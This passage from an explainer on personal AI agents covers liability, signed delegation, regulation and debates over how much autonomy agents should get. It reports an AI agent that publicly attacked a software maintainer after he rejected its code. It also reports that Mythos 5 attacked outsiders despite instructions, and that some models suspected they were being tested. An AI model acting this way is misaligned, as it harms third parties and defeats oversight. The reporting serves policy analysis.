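So a user's permission may be enough to keep an agent from breaking American hacking law, at least when it works through her own computer, but it doesn't override the website's terms. The broadband company could close her account or block the agent. Banks have the same dispute. Vogel reports that in October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank wouldn't let in outside agents it hadn't vetted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly.

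### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

These rules all assume that somebody can identify the person or company behind the agent. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib charting software, rejected a code change from an AI agent because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

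Nobody knew who was running the agent. Someone later came forward anonymously and said they hadn't told it to write the post. If that is true, the attack was an unintended action, but it still harmed Shambaugh. AB 316 would stop the operator from using the agent's autonomy as a defence in a Californian court, but Shambaugh would first have to find out whom to sue.

### Identifiers and signed delegation

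An agent identifier is a label that links an agent to its provider or operator. A digital signature can prove that the label is genuine. Signed delegation goes further and also proves whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that builds on the systems people already use to sign in to one website with an account from another. For the broadband errand, it might work like this:

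1. The user signs in to an identity service and sets limits: broadband for her address, at most £30 a month, for no longer than a year.
2. The service issues a signed record of these limits that names her agent.
3. The agent presents the record to the broadband company, whose software checks the signature.
4. The software refuses the £38 contract because it exceeds the limits, and both sides keep the record as evidence.

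This would also strengthen the user's legal position. If the company accepted the contract anyway, it could hardly claim that it thought she had agreed. But a limit on price wouldn't stop the agent from mentioning her friend's benefits.

An agent that uses a customer's own phone and login looks just like the customer to the bank. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a banker who built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would notice them. Banks therefore have a strong reason to want remedies such as the proposed "know-your-agent" checks, which would confirm the identities of the person and the agent, and the agent's permission to act.

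Identifiers can also make it easier to track people. The user can compare broadband prices today without giving her name. If her agent had to show the same identifier everywhere, companies could link those visits to her searches about debt or illness. An agent could instead use a different pseudonym for each service, and a trusted organisation could reveal the user's identity under a court order. That organisation would hold a very sensitive list linking pseudonyms to people. Services could also let agents read public pages without an identifier and require one only for actions such as paying or publishing.

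A rule for large providers might not have helped Shambaugh, because people can run agents with free software on their own computers. Matplotlib could require contributors to verify their identity, but it would lose some of the many people who contribute to open-source software under pseudonyms.

### What public rules require of agents

Few public rules deal with agents specifically. The table compares the main ones in the EU, Singapore and the United States.

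| Rule or programme | What it requires or asks for | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight duty | People must be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems | Yes | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Companies should limit agents' access, assign responsibility, require approval for risky steps, test and monitor agents, and inform users | No | Published in January 2026 |
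| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Industry and government should develop standards for agents' security and identity | No | Began in February 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Companies must not treat consumers unfairly or deceive them | Yes | The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI |

The EU's oversight duty is the strictest. It requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can avoid trusting the output too much. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It covers only high-risk uses, so it would apply to an agent that screens job applicants but generally not to one that shops for broadband.

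Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If a human salesperson had answered the chat, the user's agent should have made clear that it was software.

Singapore's framework deals most directly with the problems of agents. It advises companies to decide which steps need a person's approval, such as irreversible ones, and to check that this approval still works as people get used to trusting the agent. But the framework is voluntary, so it gives neither the user nor her friend a new right to compensation.

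The United States has no general federal law on agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the standards initiative, which could eventually give websites a common way to recognise agents and check their permissions. Vogel also describes a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Such a law would be better suited to cases where an agent hacks into a company than to cases where it picks the wrong broadband contract.

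For now, American regulators mostly use older laws. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can already act against deceptive claims about personal agents. For example, a provider could break the law by advertising that its agent always asks before signing a contract if the agent often doesn't.

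## How much autonomy and personal access should agents be given?

Most people who build or study agents want them to have some access, with limits, but disagree about where to set the limits, when to relax them and who should hold the data. There are six main answers, and some are compatible. For example, someone could oppose fully autonomous agents and also want users to control their own data.

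### Don't build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risk to people. The researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. Some effects are mixed. For example, an agent that does more can save its user more time, but can also leave more errors to find and fix. They concluded that autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against the harms, and recommend agents that leave people some control.

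They use "fully autonomous" to mean able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". If developers decide which code an agent can use, they can block certain actions in advance, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code may find a way to take those actions that the developers didn't foresee. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also opposes full autonomy, but defines it as AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

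A ban is difficult to apply because useful agents already write their own code. Codex is built to write code, and Muse can write its own connectors. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, so a ban based on the table would cover both products. Their written definition is narrower and excludes agents that work within predefined constraints. Codex's sandbox and Muse's Sentinel are such constraints, so both products fall outside the ban as long as those limits hold. A ban based on this definition is more practical, but somebody has to check the limits. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would require evaluators to measure an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

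### Let the most capable systems advise

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants the most capable AI to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training can give models goals nobody chose, because models learn to imitate people and to please them. The paper invokes the precautionary principle because it considers the possible harm extreme and its likelihood unknown, and it proposes Scientist AI as a safer design that would only explain and predict.

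Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. Software labels the training data by source. If a broadband company's website advertises "the lowest price in town", the data records that the company made this claim, not that it is true.
2. A model learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence. Training never rewards it for what happens after somebody uses its answer.
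3. Before an action goes ahead, ordinary code asks the model how likely it is to cause harm. If the action would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, the code blocks it.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and nothing in the training pushes the model towards them. But the proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and the paper sets requirements for the labelling step without giving a working method.

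People want agents that can do things like renew a driving licence, which a predictor can't do. When the podcaster Robert Wiblin raised this objection in April 2026, Bengio replied that companies could first use the predictor to check the actions of existing agents. Later, software could use it to identify which action would probably achieve the user's goal safely, then take that action. This would give people the agents they want but bring back the agency that the original design left out. Bengio expects the safety guarantees to still apply. His non-profit, LawZero, is still working on such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and its July proof doesn't cover them. Funding is another obstacle, since LawZero had raised about $35 million and a full-scale model would cost billions.

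The proposal also does little to limit personal access. A predictor would need to know a good deal about the keyboard seller to judge whether he would mind Muse giving out his address.

### Widen access in steps

OpenAI and Meta argue that developers can't foresee every problem and have to learn from real use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes moving forward in "incremental steps" while measuring and testing continuously. Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026, months before its launch. Sheasha admits that letting Muse run unattended in staff inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned".

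OpenAI's handling of payments is a good example of caution. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), a dot can pay through a feature called Wallet only after the user has reviewed the shop, items, total and card, then confirmed with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot never receives the real card details. According to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), OpenAI first offered Wallet to adult Pro subscribers in the United States, then extended it to American Plus subscribers in December.

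However, expanding access in steps makes people safer only if the safeguards have to work before each next step. OpenAI told Ortiz that efficiency improvements had made it possible to offer dots to Plus subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier given two reasons for starting with Pro subscribers: the computing power that dots need and the chance to learn how people use them. Neither explanation included a safety requirement that dots had to meet first. Business customers can try dots at no extra cost until 13 January, when OpenAI will turn them on by default.

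The companies can reply that they do hold products back for safety reasons. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests after finding that it might be able to break into well-protected systems. Real use also reveals problems that testers don't imagine, such as a buyer turning up at night for a keyboard. But any harm from these problems falls on users and third parties. The companies' case would be much stronger if they announced in advance which results would lead them to widen access and which would lead them to withdraw it.

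### Microsoft's draft code and the trusted insider

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, proposes rules for how a model should behave, whatever access it has. The code ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. For example, an agent that followed the code while trying to renew a licence online would stop if it learned that online renewal isn't allowed after a change of name.

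Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A code also protects people only if the model follows it. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after being explicitly told not to.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control, The Next Web reports in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He recommends that an authorised person always be able to stop a model mid-task, a precaution that doesn't rely on the model's obedience. The comparison with insiders is useful because companies already limit what trusted employees can do alone, for instance by requiring two signatures on a large payment. It works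 less well for households, which have no security department, and for mistakes that a model, unlike an employee, can make in a million homes at once.

### Govern agents like other technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool that people can and should control. They call it "normal" but still important, like electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They favour policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They doubt that developers can make AI safe by working on the model alone, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For personal agents, this suggests relying on institutions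 such as consumer law, banks' fraud checks and data protection regulators.

Personal agents have spread much faster than the rules for them. Millions of people installed Muse within weeks of its launch, while the EU has postponed its human oversight requirement. Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* argues that the legal system is far from equipped to deal with agents. It cites findings that 12% to 20% of the agent add-ons in some public collections were malicious.

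One reply, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, is that installing an agent takes minutes but reorganising a business or household around it takes far longer. The limited evidence on delegated errands supports their view, and courts and regulators have already begun to apply older laws. This reply works well for agents' effect on the economy but less well for privacy, because an agent can read years of messages on the day its user connects a mailbox.

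### Keep the data apart from the model

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, wants to separate personal data from the AI systems that use it. His main concern is integrity, which means keeping data accurate and protecting it from unauthorised changes. A personal data store would accept information from many sources and make it available to any model. It could prove to a bank, for example, that the data was accurate and complete. Users would decide who could see each part of their data, and they could check who had looked at it. The store would also have to resist attack and be easy to use. If an assistant wrongly noted that a user was vegan, she could correct the record once, and the correction would apply to every assistant she used.

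Stanford HAI's March 2026 workshop produced a similar design, in which software between the data store and the agent releases only what a task needs. In one example, a family moves to another state, and a parent lets the new clinic read only their son's vaccination record.

Earlier attempts at such stores struggled. Stanford HAI attributes this to the effort of running them and the shortage of compatible services, and adds that the companies with the most personal data benefit from keeping it where it is. But it argues that language models make a store easier to fill and edit, because people can describe their preferences in ordinary words, and that agents working across many applications make a shared store more valuable. Schneier adds that AI developers and data security specialists have different skills, so each group could improve its part independently. He works on a data store at Inrupt,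 which gives him a commercial interest in the idea.

Schneier claims that an AI system couldn't easily manipulate people who control their own data, because they could see what it was using. That seems too optimistic, since even a perfectly accurate store of personal data wouldn't stop an agent from choosing the £430 insurance policy that earned the agent's provider a commission.

### Will errors fall faster than access grows?

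Supporters of gradual widening expect agents to become safer as they gain access, while Mitchell and colleagues expect each loss of human control to add risk. The expected harm to one user is roughly

n × p × d

where n is the number of actions the agent takes, p is the chance that an action is harmful and d is the average damage. If p halves in a year but the user delegates five times as many actions, she can expect two and a half times as many harmful ones. If the new actions include payments, d probably rises too.

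The most useful evidence would be independent counts of serious harm per user before and after several expansions of agents' access. If harm rose each time, people who favor expanding access gradually should accept that the safeguards weren't keeping up. If it kept falling as users gave agents more control, people who agree with Mitchell and colleagues should accept that more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk.

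### Does competition permit restraint?

Bengio told Wiblin that AI companies face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which cutting corners on safety is rational for each of them but bad for everyone. He therefore thinks we need international agreements as well as technical solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that competition can also hurt careless companies. Among makers of self-driving cars, Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo survived.

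OpenAI's conduct partly supports both sides. It launched dots three weeks after Meta's Muse and less than a day after delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The delay shows that a leading company can hold back a product, but it doesn't show that the company would do so for long while a rival gained customers.

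Pessimists who think competition will keep companies from limiting agents voluntarily should reconsider if a company withheld a popular agent feature for many months on safety grounds, with no law requiring it, while a competitor sold the same feature. If companies repeatedly dropped their own published limits soon after a rival's launch, optimists should reconsider their trust in voluntary restraint.

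### Does usefulness require one store of personal data?

The best argument for giving an agent access to everything is that it can't use a fact it doesn't have, and the best argument against is that most tasks need very little. OpenAI's Presence, a service for business agents, gives each agent only the knowledge and access its job requires. Those limits are easier to set for a billing agent, whose job is predictable, than for a personal agent, which might handle a school trip in the morning and a tax form in the afternoon.

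Schneier and Stanford HAI agree that combining personal data is useful, but they object to letting an AI company hold it and want to control how much of it each agent sees. A user-controlled store would still be a very attractive target for thieves. The software that releases the data would also have to judge what each task needs, which current models do badly.

Users may not want to make these decisions themselves. In Xu and Li (2026), *From Fragmentation to Integration*, 116 Americans compared nine ideas for agents that would manage their privacy. In the three most popular ideas, the agent had partial or full autonomy to deal with data that people had already shared. Participants judged illustrated stories rather than working products, so they may have overlooked how much such an agent would need to read.

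Researchers could settle much of the disagreement over access by giving two versions of an agent the same few months of errands. One would have all the user's data, and the other would receive only what separate software released for each task. If the restricted version completed nearly as many errands and overshared far less, there would be little reason to give agents full access. If it kept failing at ordinary errands even after years of engineering, supporters of separation should admit that the privacy they want makes agents much less useful.

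### Do today's incidents foretell larger ones?

In an October 2026 letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio argues that researchers predicted most of today's harms years or even decades ago. If the same theories are right about more capable systems, much worse harms will follow. People who see these incidents as engineering faults expect that better permissions, closed networks and clearer instructions would prevent most of them.

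The trend across models doesn't yet support either side. Newer Claude models attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5 in simulated exercises, but they often suspected they were being tested. Clearer evidence would require tests that models can't tell from real work, with the known faults in the set-up corrected. If successive, more capable models overstepped less often and less seriously in such tests, Bengio's supporters would have good reason to worry less. If the models overstepped more, it would be hard to blame the set-up, and the case for keeping the most capable models away from people's accounts would be much stronger.
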